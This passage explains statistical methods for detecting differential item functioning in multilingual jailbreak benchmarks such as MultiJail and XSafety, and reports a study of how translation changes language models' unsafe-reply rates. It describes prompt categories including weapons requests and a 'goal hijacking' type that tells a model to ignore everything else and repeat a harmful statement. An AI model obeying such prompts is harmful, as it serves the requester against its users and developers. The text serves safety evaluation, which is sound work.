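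The method still needs enough test-takers. Fu and Monfils's program by default requires at least 100 in each group and 400 in total, whereas Zhang and colleagues had 61 test-takers in each language.

### Lord's chi-square and the likelihood-ratio test

If the IRT model is right, an item without DIF has the same curve in both languages, so an analyst can test for DIF by comparing the curves. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at ETS, published a way to do this in 1977 and 1980. The analyst fits the IRT model separately to the English and the Swahili replies. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero point, so the analyst then needs anchor items to place both sets of estimates on one scale.

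The analyst then divides the difference between the two estimates of an item's difficulty by the standard error of that difference. Suppose a prompt's estimated difficulty is 0 in English, with a standard error of 0.3, and 1.1 in Swahili, with a standard error of 0.4. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the test statistic is 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2. Its square, 4.84, exceeds 3.84, so the difference is significant.

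Under the 2PL model, an item's curve also depends on its discrimination, and Lord's chi-square tests both properties together:

χ² = d′ (S₁ + S₂)⁻¹ d

d holds the two differences, one in discrimination and one in difficulty. For each language, S₁ and S₂ contain the squared standard errors of the two estimates and a measure of how their errors vary together. The formula extends the simple calculation to both differences at once, and χ² must exceed 5.99 to be significant. A difference in either property can make χ² large, so the test detects both uniform and non-uniform DIF, but identifying the type requires looking at the two differences separately.

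The likelihood-ratio test, which David Thissen, Lynne Steinberg and colleagues developed in the 1980s, avoids the separate fits. The analyst fits one IRT model to the replies in both languages, twice. In the first fit, the prompt under study must have the same difficulty and discrimination in both languages. In the second, they may differ. Anchor items keep the same values throughout, and the average trait may differ between the languages, so that impact doesn't look like DIF. The test statistic is

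G² = 2 × (log-likelihood of the second fit − log-likelihood of the first)

If freeing the prompt's two properties raises the log-likelihood from −5,000 to −4,996, G² is 8. That exceeds 5.99, so the prompt has significant DIF (p = 0.02). Freeing only the difficulty tests for uniform DIF.

Both tests depend on the IRT model having the right shape and on having enough data to estimate the curves. Lord's chi-square also needs good standard errors. A prompt that nearly all language models refuse is also a problem here, because its difficulty lies far below their trait levels and the replies give little information about how far below. The likelihood-ratio test also requires the analyst to refit the IRT model for each prompt, which means thousands of fits for 315 prompts and nine comparisons with English.

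### SIBTEST

*A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences* (Shealy and Stout, 1993) starts from the idea that an item with DIF measures a second trait, besides the one the test is meant to measure, on which the groups differ. For example, a harmful request that uses drug slang may measure knowledge of slang as well as resistance to harmful requests. If models know less Swahili slang than English slang, they may fail to recognise the Swahili request as harmful, even when they match the English group on resistance.

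In SIBTEST, the analyst divides the test into suspect prompts and a matching set assumed to be free of DIF. At each score on the matching set, the analyst subtracts one language's average rate of safe responses to a suspect prompt from the other's. The measure of DIF is the weighted average of these gaps, with more weight on scores that more models have. In the invented example, the gaps are 0.25 in the low band and 0.15 in the high band. The bands are equally large, so the average is 0.20, or 20 percentage points, before any correction. To test for significance, the analyst divides the average by its standard error.

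The correction is needed because scores contain chance error. Suppose the average score on the matching set is 90% in English and 80% in Swahili, and that 80% of the variation in scores within each language reflects real differences between models. A score of 85% is below average in English, so a model with that score probably has a slightly higher true level, with a best estimate of 90 − 0.8 × 5 = 86%. In Swahili the same score is above average, and the best estimate is 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 84%. The English model is therefore probably safer, even though the scores match. Without a correction, a prompt with no DIF could look slightly harder in Swahili. SIBTEST adjusts the rates of safe responses to what they would be if both models had a true level of 85%.

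According to Shealy and Stout, the correction prevents the extra false positives that a difference in the groups' levels usually causes. In their simulations, SIBTEST performed about as well as Mantel–Haenszel on single items. Chang, Mazzeo and Roussos (1995) point out in *Detecting DIF for Polytomously Scored Items* that SIBTEST also has the advantage of not requiring estimates of item curves.

SIBTEST can also test several prompts together, such as all those about weapons. If ten prompts each have a gap of 5 percentage points, the total gap is 50 points, ten times the gap for one prompt, while the chance error grows only about threefold if the errors are independent. The joint test could therefore detect a weakness that is too small to find in any one prompt. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel. This can also happen within a single prompt, so the original version can miss non-uniform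 DIF when the gap changes direction between low and high overall scores. A later version tests for this crossing pattern.

Since SIBTEST measures gaps in probability and not in logits, the same prompt shift gives a smaller result among very safe models.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Matches on | Tests whether | Non-uniform DIF | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Total score, in bands | The common odds ratio is 1 | Can miss it | Safe and unsafe replies in the same bands |
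| Logistic regression | Total score | Adding language improves the prediction | Yes, with the T × G term | A log-odds relation between score and response |
| Lord's chi-square | θ | Difficulty and discrimination are equal | Yes, under the 2PL model | Anchors, a correct IRT model, good standard errors |
| IRT likelihood ratio | θ | Freeing the item's properties improves the fit | Yes, under the 2PL model | Anchors, a correct IRT model, many fits |
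| SIBTEST | Corrected score on a matching set | The average gap is zero | Only in the later version | A matching set without DIF |

Methods that match on total score in effect use the prompts in that score as anchors, so the score is a fair basis for matching only if most of those prompts have no DIF. A common remedy is to remove flagged prompts from the score and run the analysis again. Zwick found that this helps when most of the DIF is in one direction but can lower detection rates when the DIF is balanced between directions.

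Matching on total score works best when the 1PL model holds. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) starts from Holland and Thayer's proof that, under that model, items with identical curves in both groups pass the Mantel–Haenszel test, provided the score includes the item under study. This result does not hold in general when discrimination varies between items. If one group has a higher level of the trait being measured, sharply discriminating items can seem to favour it and weakly discriminating items can seem to favour the other group, even if no item has DIF.

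*Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study by ACT, which runs a US college admission test, found a similar pattern in real exam data. Highly discriminating items tended to favour white candidates, and less discriminating items tended to favour minority candidates. But in the simulation that followed, neither discrimination nor any other factor raised the rate of false flags above the expected level. Paek likewise considers the problem minor for tests of about 40 items, because scores on longer tests contain less chance error.

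DIF is harder to detect reliably in jailbreak tests. MultiJail has 315 prompts, but a prompt that every model refuses adds nothing to the matching, so the test is effectively shorter. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, item discrimination ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, very far from the equal discrimination that the 1PL model assumes. Some of the DIF that score-based methods find in such data could therefore be an artifact of the matching.

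No method is best for every purpose. In *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*, Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014) found that Mantel–Haenszel detected uniform DIF better than the IRT likelihood-ratio test did in simulations. A simpler test estimates fewer quantities, so it needs less data when its assumptions are right.

The methods agree only loosely on real safety data. Zhang and colleagues ranked about 158 prompts by how much DIF each method found. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Lord's chi-square agreed with logistic regression at 0.36 and with Mantel–Haenszel at 0.24. Both values are too high to be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues take them as support for using Lord's test. But they are low enough that a list of the twenty worst prompts would depend heavily on the method. An auditor who wants to name individual prompts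 should check that at least two methods flag them.

### Significance and effect size

A significance test shows whether an analyst can rule out a shift of exactly zero, so with enough replies even a trivial shift is significant. If 61 test-takers each answer a prompt ten times in each of two languages, they give 1,220 replies. If these were independent and had the same mix of safe and unsafe replies as the invented example, an odds ratio of 1.35 would be significant, even though it equals a D of −0.7, well inside class A. At that ratio, a model with a 73% chance of a safe response in English would have about a 67% chance in Swahili.

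Gesicki, in *Decision rules based on hypothesis tests and effect sizes*, writes that analysts at first used logistic regression strictly as a significance test and so flagged many items whose DIF made no practical difference. Later rules also require a minimum effect size, usually measured by Nagelkerke's R². It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better a model predicts the replies than their overall average does. The increase from one model to the next, ΔR², shows how much language improves the prediction. Fu and Monfils use limits that Jodoin and Gierl proposed in 2001. A significant result is class A if ΔR² is below 0.035, class B if it is at least 0.035 but below 0.070, and class C if it is 0.070 or more.

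For the invented prompt, R² rises by 0.057, from 0.268 in Model 0 to 0.325 in Model 1. This puts the prompt in class B, although Mantel–Haenszel with its usual correction put it in class A. The two methods classify the same 80 replies differently because their p-values fall on opposite sides of 5%. Reporting the estimate with its margin of error, here an odds ratio of 3.0 with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 8.7, is more informative than reporting the letter alone.

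Chi-square values can also exaggerate how much more DIF one set of prompts has than another. In Zhang and colleagues' logistic regressions, the median chi-square was 20 for the prompts they chose as anchors and 52 for the other candidates. The median ΔR² hardly differed, at 0.056 and 0.063, so by that measure the typical anchor had nearly as much DIF as the typical rejected prompt.

An effect size needs a scale that suits the purpose. R² depends on how much the models differ from each other, and the threshold of 1.5 for D is a convention from exams. In a safety test, we mostly care about how many more unsafe replies a prompt draws in Swahili than in another language from models that people use. An analyst can calculate this from the fitted statistical model, for example by comparing the predicted probability of a safe response in each language for a language model with an average safety level.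 The analyst can decide in advance what difference would matter.

### Testing hundreds of prompts in ten languages

Comparing MultiJail's 315 prompts in each of nine languages with English requires 2,835 tests. If no prompt had DIF, testing at the 5% level would still produce about 142 flags. The ACT study warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be false. In MultiJail, 150 flagged prompt-language combinations might be almost all false alarms, even if individual examples look convincing.

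The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each test would then need a p-value below 0.000018, or a chi-square above about 18 instead of 3.84. This limits the chance of even one false flag in the whole analysis to 5%, but it would miss most moderate shifts.

An auditor who will review the flagged prompts can usually accept a few false flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. For example, the 200th smallest of 2,835 p-values has to be at most 200 × 0.05 / 2,835 = 0.0035. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and flags it and all smaller ones. If that gives 200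 flags, about ten should be false on average.

This guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some forms of positive dependence. In a multilingual test, all nine comparisons for a prompt share the same English replies, so they are not independent. If a prompt got unusually many safe replies in English by chance, it would look too hard in all nine other languages. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version of the procedure allows any form of dependence, but with 2,835 tests it divides the limits by about 8.5.

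Running fewer tests may be better. With a separate G term for each language, logistic regression can test whether a prompt behaves differently in any of the nine languages. This takes 315 tests instead of 2,835, and the analyst then compares individual languages only for the flagged prompts. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues replace separate tests with one model that estimates all the prompt shifts and pulls them towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

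All these corrections assume that the p-values are right. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* lists test length, sample size and differences between the groups' averages among the factors that can change the rate of false positives. Zhang and colleagues measured this rate in simulated data with the same dimensions as their own data. Their rule flagged a prompt if Lord's chi-square was significant at the 5% level and the difficulties differed by more than 0.5 logits. It wrongly flagged about 11% of the prompts without DIF, even though the second condition should have pushed the rate below 5%. It found only 32 to 40% of the prompts with DIF, partly because most of the simulated shifts were 0.46 logits, just under the limit.

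Suppose a quarter of the 2,835 combinations really had such a shift. At these rates, the rule would flag about 255 of them correctly and about 234 others wrongly, so nearly half of the flags would be false. An analyst can measure the false-positive rate by randomly splitting the English replies to each prompt into two sets and testing for DIF between them. Both sets are in English, so every flag is a false positive. This check detects errors caused by sampling and the test itself, but not those caused by matching models at different levels, because the two sets have the same average level.

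Even when a method correctly flags a prompt, it tends to overestimate the size of the DIF, because a prompt is more likely to pass the threshold when chance has inflated its estimate. If each model has answered every prompt ten times, the analyst can reduce this bias by using five of the replies to flag prompts and the other five to estimate their DIF.

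## What has a DIF analysis of jailbreak prompts found?

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University published their DIF analysis of MultiJail in May 2026 and revised it in August. They found that translation shifts most prompts modestly and a few enormously. They also found that about a third of the models they tested were least safe in English, contrary to the 2023 studies. Both results hold under repeated measurement, but four related models account for most of the English result. One prompt also produces much of the apparent pattern across types of harm.

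### The test-takers and their replies

The 61 test-takers come from only 16 models. Most models ran at four sampling settings, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random). Google's Gemini models account for 24 of the test-takers, xAI's Grok for 16, OpenAI's GPT for 12, Anthropic's Claude for 5 and DeepSeek for 4. Most are small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models have since appeared. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they accessed the models through the developers' interfaces, so they could not look inside a model to see why it refused.

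The data contain about 1.9 million replies, ten from each test-taker to each of 315 prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, and the analysis treated the 0.7% that were invalid or absent as missing data. Average unsafe rates across all languages ranged from 2.3% for the safest Claude test-taker to 28.1% for the least safe Grok test-taker.

When the same prompt was repeated, replies varied most in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili and least in English. A test with only one reply per prompt is therefore noisiest in the languages that cause the most concern.

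### The equation, term by term

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The subscripts show what each term depends on: i is the prompt, j the test-taker and L the language.

| Term | Meaning | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| θⱼ | The test-taker's level in English | 61 |
| δⱼL | How far the test-taker departs from that level in another language | 549 |
| βᵢ | The prompt's difficulty in English | 315 |
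| γL | Extra difficulty of every prompt in the language | 9 |
| τᵢL | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 2,835 |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe test-takers | 315 |

The median absolute prompt shift was 0.46 logits. At the average discrimination of 2.72, this shift changes the log-odds by 1.25, which would lower a 95% chance of a safe response to 84%. The typical shift therefore matters, but it is far from enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

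Because α multiplies τ, a large τ does not always mean a large change in behaviour. A shift of 8 logits on a prompt with a discrimination of 0.27 has the same effect on the log-odds as a shift of 0.8 on a prompt with a discrimination of 2.7. Ranking prompts by τ alone can therefore put weakly discriminating prompts at the top. To find the prompts whose safety changes most, an auditor should rank them by the change in probability.

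The split between γ and τ depends largely on 40 anchor prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the anchors with a custom heuristic and did not try other numbers of anchors.

### Where the prompt shifts occur

About 59% of the shifts were positive, meaning the prompt was harder to answer safely after translation. The other 41% were negative, so translation often makes a harmful request easier to refuse.

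To compare languages, Zhang and colleagues counted the prompts in each language with a positive shift larger than the size of that language's overall effect (τ > |γ|). In Javanese, 44% of the 275 prompts outside the anchor set met this condition, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

These shares are hard to compare across languages because the threshold depends on γ, the language's overall effect. A shift of 0.2 would count in a language where γ is 0.1 but not in one where it is 0.3. The average absolute shift has no such threshold. It ranks the languages differently, and only the result for Javanese is clear on both measures. Javanese is still first, at 0.89 logits, but Korean is second, at 0.78, and Swahili, at 0.60, is below Vietnamese, Bengali and Arabic.

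Zhang and colleagues took the 100 largest positive shifts in single prompts and averaged them by type of harm, using MultiJail's tags. Theft had the highest average, at 4.0 logits. Weapons averaged 2.7 and discrimination 2.2. They conclude that large shifts cluster in physical harms, and point to earlier work in which models represented physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

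Most of the evidence for theft comes from one prompt, a request about hot-wiring a car that was mistranslated in Bengali. It accounts for seven of the 15 largest shifts in the study, ranging from 5.0 in Italian to 8.6 in Swahili, and at least eight of the 18 theft entries in the top 100. Without those eight, the theft entries average about 2.1, roughly the same as discrimination. In Bengali, test-takers responded safely to the hot-wiring prompt 43% of the time, compared with 91% for theft prompts in general.

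Weapons are a better case, with 16 of the 100 entries. One prompt, about mailing anthrax, has a shift of 4.9 in Swahili, and another, about household goods that could kill someone undetected, has a shift of 4.5 in Chinese. But fraud, which isn't a physical harm, has a slightly higher average than weapons. The averages also cover only prompts that were already in the top 100, so they are weak evidence about a typical weapons prompt. Across all prompts, language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so an auditor can't predict from the topic alone which prompts will shift.

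Results on a second data set, XSafety, are also inconclusive. The largest shifts were in two categories that describe how a request is phrased rather than the type of harm. Wang and colleagues call these categories "unsafe instruction topic" (for example, a request for a joke about feminism) and "goal hijacking" (where the prompt tells the model to ignore everything else and repeat a harmful statement).

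The shifts are stable for these test-takers. Estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90, and when Zhang and colleagues reran the estimation with different random starting points, 90 of the top 100 shifts stayed in the top 100. Changing the reference language has a much larger effect. When they replaced English with another language, the ranking of harm types changed little, but the new top 100 typically shared only about 55 entries with the original. We'd expect this if some shifts come from odd English wording, such as the idiom "hot-wire", which looks like a shift in every other language when English is the reference.

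Shifts this large also occur outside safety tests. Dhar and colleagues flagged an average of 48% of their translated mathematics questions and 32% of their translated general-knowledge questions, while limiting false flags to about 5% of all flags. Swahili had the highest share of flagged questions or tied for it.

The number of flags also depends on what the analyst matches on. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied Mantel–Haenszel to HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, to compare developers instead of languages. After matching 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, they flagged 13 of 398 prompts. When they matched the models separately within three kinds of prompt (direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text), only one flag remained. They warn that the narrower matching may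 have hidden real differences between the developers, and an analysis with groups this small can miss all but large DIF.

The same question arises for languages, because Zhang and colleagues match test-takers on one overall level. For example, matching only on resistance to weapons requests could hide a weakness specific to weapons requests in Swahili.

### Models that are least safe in English

On MultiJail, 22 of the 61 test-takers had their highest unsafe rate in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. This appears in the equation as a positive δ outside English. The other models mostly followed the older pattern. GPT models, for example, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

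The gap is large for Grok. Its 16 test-takers gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the gap comes from the eight test-takers that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The eight that reason first gave fewer unsafe replies in both languages, but still more in English (10.0%) than in Bengali (6.8%).

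The result may mean very little for DeepSeek. Its unsafe rate was about 3% across all languages, so English could be its worst language by a tiny margin. The count of 22 gives that margin the same weight as Grok's gap of ten percentage points.

The count also includes the same models more than once, at different temperatures. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their equation to one setting per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. We'd expect only one or two if each model's worst language among the ten were random. But four of the six are versions of Grok, which probably share much of their safety training.

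English was also the least safe language on average across all test-takers, but that average depends heavily on which models were sampled. Grok models make up about a quarter of the sample and alone add about 2.5 percentage points to the gap between English and Bengali. With fewer Grok models, another language could easily have come last.

### Did Grok understand the prompts?

Grok might look safer outside English only because it understands other languages less well. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label Grok's replies as either genuine or showing incomprehension, for example by asking for a translation. They then removed the replies that showed incomprehension and those that the developer's interface had blocked.

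| Language | Replies showing incomprehension | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

In the three low-resource languages, 2.2% of the replies showed a lack of understanding. Removing those replies changed each rate by less than one percentage point, and English remained 6 to 10 points worse than the others.

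The check rules out open confusion but not shallow understanding, because under its instructions any refusal of a harmful request counted as genuine. A model that refused only because it recognised the word for "bomb" would pass, even if it had no idea what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 replies from test-takers that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in well-resourced languages and short refusals in the others. That pattern would fit either real resistance or refusals triggered by a few alarming words.

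### Does the reversal appear elsewhere?

On XSafety, with one reply per prompt, 22 of 53 test-takers were least safe in English. The count was also 22 on MultiJail, but this is a coincidence. The XSafety group has eight fewer Grok test-takers and includes eight GPT test-takers that were not in the MultiJail group.

The GPT result probably comes from the difference in languages between the two tests. XSafety shares only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali with MultiJail, and it lacks Swahili and Javanese, where GPT models often did worst. Removing a model's worst language from a test can make English its worst, even if the model hasn't changed. "Least safe in English" therefore means least safe among the languages in that test, and XSafety supports the reversal for GPT much less than the count suggests.

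*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) gives weak support to the DeepSeek result and none to the Grok one. It compared 14 models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on a mix of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts. On a scale where 1 means the model refused everything, Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both. Two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher on the mix, and seven of the 14 models scored lower, by up to 0.12. But Grok 4.3 is a different model from those in the MultiJail study, and the three other languages are all well resourced.

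The older pattern appeared in an open-weight model, a kind that Zhang and colleagues did not test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts from HarmBench, but gave five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 9.3% across the five languages. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 5%. The study relied on machine translation and an automatic judge, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results.

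Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal and call both speculative. One is that safety filters react more readily to words from low-resource languages. The other is that people wrote the prompts in English to get past English safeguards, and the prompts work less well after translation.

The second explanation fits the data poorly. Deng and colleagues took 300 of the MultiJail prompts from Anthropic's collection and kept only the first sentence of each conversation, so these prompts are unlikely to contain an elaborate trick. Of XSafety's 14 categories, 13 come from a Chinese test, so English authorship can't explain a reversal there, even though Zhang and colleagues describe XSafety as mainly written in English.

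They also list the prompts' English origin as a separate limitation, since translated prompts may miss attacks that a native speaker would invent. So the study shows that Grok resists these requests better in Bengali than in English, but not that it is safer for people who use it in Bengali.

### Does the model predict new replies?

A model with more than 4,000 estimated values can fit almost any data, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether theirs could predict replies that were not used to fit it. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen safe reply a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe reply.

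Suppose the model predicts 0.9 and 0.6 for two replies that turn out safe, and 0.7 and 0.3 for two that turn out unsafe. Of the four pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply, three are in the right order, because 0.9 is higher than both 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.6 is higher only than 0.3. The AUC is therefore 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct, but Zhang and colleagues checked this separately and found that leaving out τ made the predictions systematically wrong.

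They held out data in three ways. The lookup in the table is a simple alternative that predicts each reply from how often other test-takers responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

| Data held out | With τ | Without τ | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| All replies in one language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| All replies from one model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

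In the random test, τ raises the AUC from 0.888 to 0.940, so the shifts capture more than noise in the replies used for fitting. But this is the easiest of the three tests, because the fitting data usually included another reply from the same language model to the same prompt in the same language, differing only in temperature from the held-out one.

The prompt shifts can't be estimated for a language the model has never seen, because there are no replies to estimate them from. The AUC of 0.875 therefore comes entirely from how difficult the prompts are in other languages and how safe the test-takers are in general. This is useful because it means that most of the order in a new language can be predicted from other languages. The comparison with the lookup's 0.500 is unfair, though, since a lookup by language has no data for a new one. A better comparison would have used each prompt's average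 rate in the other nine languages, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it. The best simple method they tried, each test-taker's own average rate, reached 0.701.

Someone who only wants to predict which prompts will defeat a new developer's models does better with a table of past refusal rates than with the IRT model. The IRT model's main advantage is that it estimates how safe each model is, and it cannot do this without replies from that developer's models.

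The same test also gives the best evidence that the shifts are properties of the prompts. Adding τ improved the predictions for every held-out model family, by 0.027 on average. A shift that only reflected one developer's training would not help predict the results of another developer's models.

### How the rankings change

Ranking the 61 test-takers by θ instead of by overall unsafe rate moves 43% of them by ten or more places, although the two rankings correlate at 0.81. Small differences can produce large moves because many test-takers have similar unsafe rates. For example, all 21 from GPT, Claude and DeepSeek have rates between 2.3% and 6.6%. The settings of one model also tend to rank close together, so when one model overtakes three others, all its settings can move by about twelve places.

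Much of the change in ranking arises because the overall rate averages ten languages, whereas θ is the safety level in English. Suppose one model gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts in English and 10% in each of the nine other languages, while another gives them to 6% in every language. The first ranks as less safe by overall rate (9.2% against 6%) but has the higher θ. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two rankings within each language, using θ + δ for the IRT ranking, the agreement was above 0.90 in all ten.

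They report that Grok looks worse by overall rate than in the IRT ranking, while GPT and Gemini look better. This is puzzling because θ is the level in English, which was Grok's worst language, so the IRT ranking should make Grok look worse. The 2PL model gives more weight to prompts with high discrimination, which may be part of the reason.

Prompt shifts have little effect on these results because every model answered the same prompts in the same languages, so any mistranslation was the same for all of them. Someone who wants to know which of these models is safest in Swahili can compare their Swahili rates. The IRT model is more useful for ranking when language models have answered different prompts, because it can adjust for differences in prompt difficulty.

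## How can two language versions be put on one scale?

Every DIF method compares models at the same level, so an analyst first has to establish what counts as the same level in English and in Swahili. The models' replies aren't enough to establish this, so the analyst also has to make an assumption, usually that certain prompts, called anchors, work identically in both languages. Which prompts appear to have DIF depends on that assumption.

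### Why replies cannot fix the scale

Under the 1PL model, the chance of a safe response depends only on the difference θ − β. If we add 0.5 to every model's trait in Swahili and 0.5 to the difficulty of every Swahili prompt, that difference stays the same:

(θ + 0.5) − (β + 0.5) = θ − β

Under the new values, the models are safer and the prompts harder than under the old ones, but both sets predict exactly the same replies. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Collecting more replies would not solve it, because both sets would fit those replies equally well.

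The 2PL model also doesn't determine the size of the unit. If we double every trait and every difficulty and halve every discrimination, α(θ − β) doesn't change. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of detection methods, shows that an analyst who lets discrimination vary between groups has to fix both the zero point and the unit. Zhang and colleagues fix the unit by giving each prompt the same discrimination in every language.

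Having the same models answer in both languages does not solve the problem. Giving each model one trait value for both languages would assume that no model is less safe in Swahili than in English, and the test is supposed to check whether that is true. Dhar and colleagues use anchors to avoid assuming equal ability across languages.

### One set of replies, two lists of prompts with DIF

Suppose an analyst fits the 1PL model separately to the English and the Swahili replies to three prompts, each time setting the language models' average trait to 0. The first two rows of the table show the results. The other two show the Swahili results after the analyst moved them onto the English scale, using different anchors for each row.

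| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Models' average trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Swahili, separate fit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Swahili, prompts 1 and 2 as anchors | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Swahili, prompt 3 as anchor | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |

With prompts 1 and 2 as anchors, the analyst subtracts 0.5 from all the Swahili values. Prompt 3 then has DIF of +1.0, and the models are on average 0.5 logits less safe in Swahili. With prompt 3 as the anchor, the analyst subtracts 1.5. Prompt 3 then has no DIF, prompts 1 and 2 each have DIF of −1.0, and the models are on average 1.5 logits less safe in Swahili. In all three Swahili rows, the average model is 3.5 logits below prompt 3 and has a 3% chance of responding to it safely. The two choices of anchors fit the data equally well on any measure.

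The choice of anchor can greatly change how many people pass a test. In *A Different View on DIF*, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) invent a three-question arithmetic test for two groups of pupils, one at the end of primary school and one at the start of secondary school. The difference in difficulty between two of the questions, on the order of operations and on adding fractions, is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the third, a plain subtraction, changes relative to them. One could anchor on the first two questions because they are the larger set, or on the subtraction because the curriculum suggests that all the pupils should find it easy. With a fixed pass mark, half of the second group passes under one choice and about 10% under the other. A regulator who applied a minimum safety level from the English scale to a Swahili version would have the same problem, because whether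 a model passed could depend on the anchor.

DIF is therefore always relative to other prompts, so even a perfect DIF analysis cannot detect a bias that all prompts share. If a translator softened every request by the same amount, no prompt would stand out, and the models would look safer in Swahili.

This also limits what we can learn from Zhang and colleagues' equation, in which δ is a model's departure from its English level and γ is the extra difficulty of all prompts in a language. Adding 0.2 to γ and to every model's δ changes no prediction. Anchors don't help because they restrict only τ, the shift of individual prompts. Only the prior distributions, a Bayesian analysis's starting assumptions about likely values, can therefore separate less safe models from harder prompts. This problem doesn't affect differences between models. If one model loses 0.4 logits more than another in Swahili,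 it still does after we add the same constant to both.

### Choosing anchors from the replies

Analysts rarely know in advance which items are free of DIF, so they usually use the replies to choose anchors. *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2015) compares ways of doing this. If the anchor set is contaminated, meaning that it includes items with DIF, it can misalign the two scales and make items without DIF appear to have it.

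The simplest approach tests each item with all the others as anchors. It works when shifts in difficulty in opposite directions cancel, which Kopf and colleagues doubt happens in practice. If 40% of the prompts are one logit harder in Swahili and the rest are unchanged, the average prompt is 0.4 logits harder. Anchoring on the average then makes the unchanged prompts look 0.4 logits easier and the affected ones only 0.6 logits harder.

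Purification is meant to correct this. The analyst starts with all the other items as anchors, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the tests until the set stops changing. If many items have DIF, the first round can remove the wrong ones. Kopf and colleagues favour building the anchor set up instead. They rank the items by preliminary tests, start with the top-ranked item as the only anchor, and add the next one as long as the anchor set is smaller than the number of items that currently show no significant DIF. In their earlier simulations, this forward method found most of the DIF with few false alarms, even when all the shifts went one way, if the samples were large enough and the items were ranked by a suitable rule.

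A longer anchor set makes the tests more powerful but is more likely to include an item with DIF. According to Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2020), the usual compromise is three to five items, most often four. Studies of language models have used many more. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of their 250 mathematics questions, about 60, whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. This rule probably favours very easy and very hard questions, whose ranks can move in only one direction. Discrimination varied too much between languages for Dhar and colleagues to find a comparable set, so they tested only difficulty for DIF.

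Choosing anchors from the replies also makes the later tests less trustworthy. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that the result of purification can depend on the initial anchors and the exact procedure, and that the selection is uncertain. Wallin and Huang add that a test which treats the selected anchors as known in advance will not generally have its stated error rate. They also warn that a set of anchors can stop changing while it still contains items with DIF.

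Most of these procedures assume that only a minority of items have DIF. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, call this an opinion that no empirical evidence can prove or disprove. They also note that the same items might show DIF in a test where they are the minority but not in one where they are the majority. For example, ten requests in drug slang might be flagged for DIF among 300 plainly worded ones, but in a test made up mostly of slang, the plain requests would be flagged instead.

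### Methods without a fixed set of anchors

Some methods choose the scale and estimate the DIF together. One rule is to choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the DIF effects. In an example from Wallin and Huang, five items have shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Anchoring on the last item would change the shifts to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, whose absolute values add up to 2.6, so the original scale is better under this rule.

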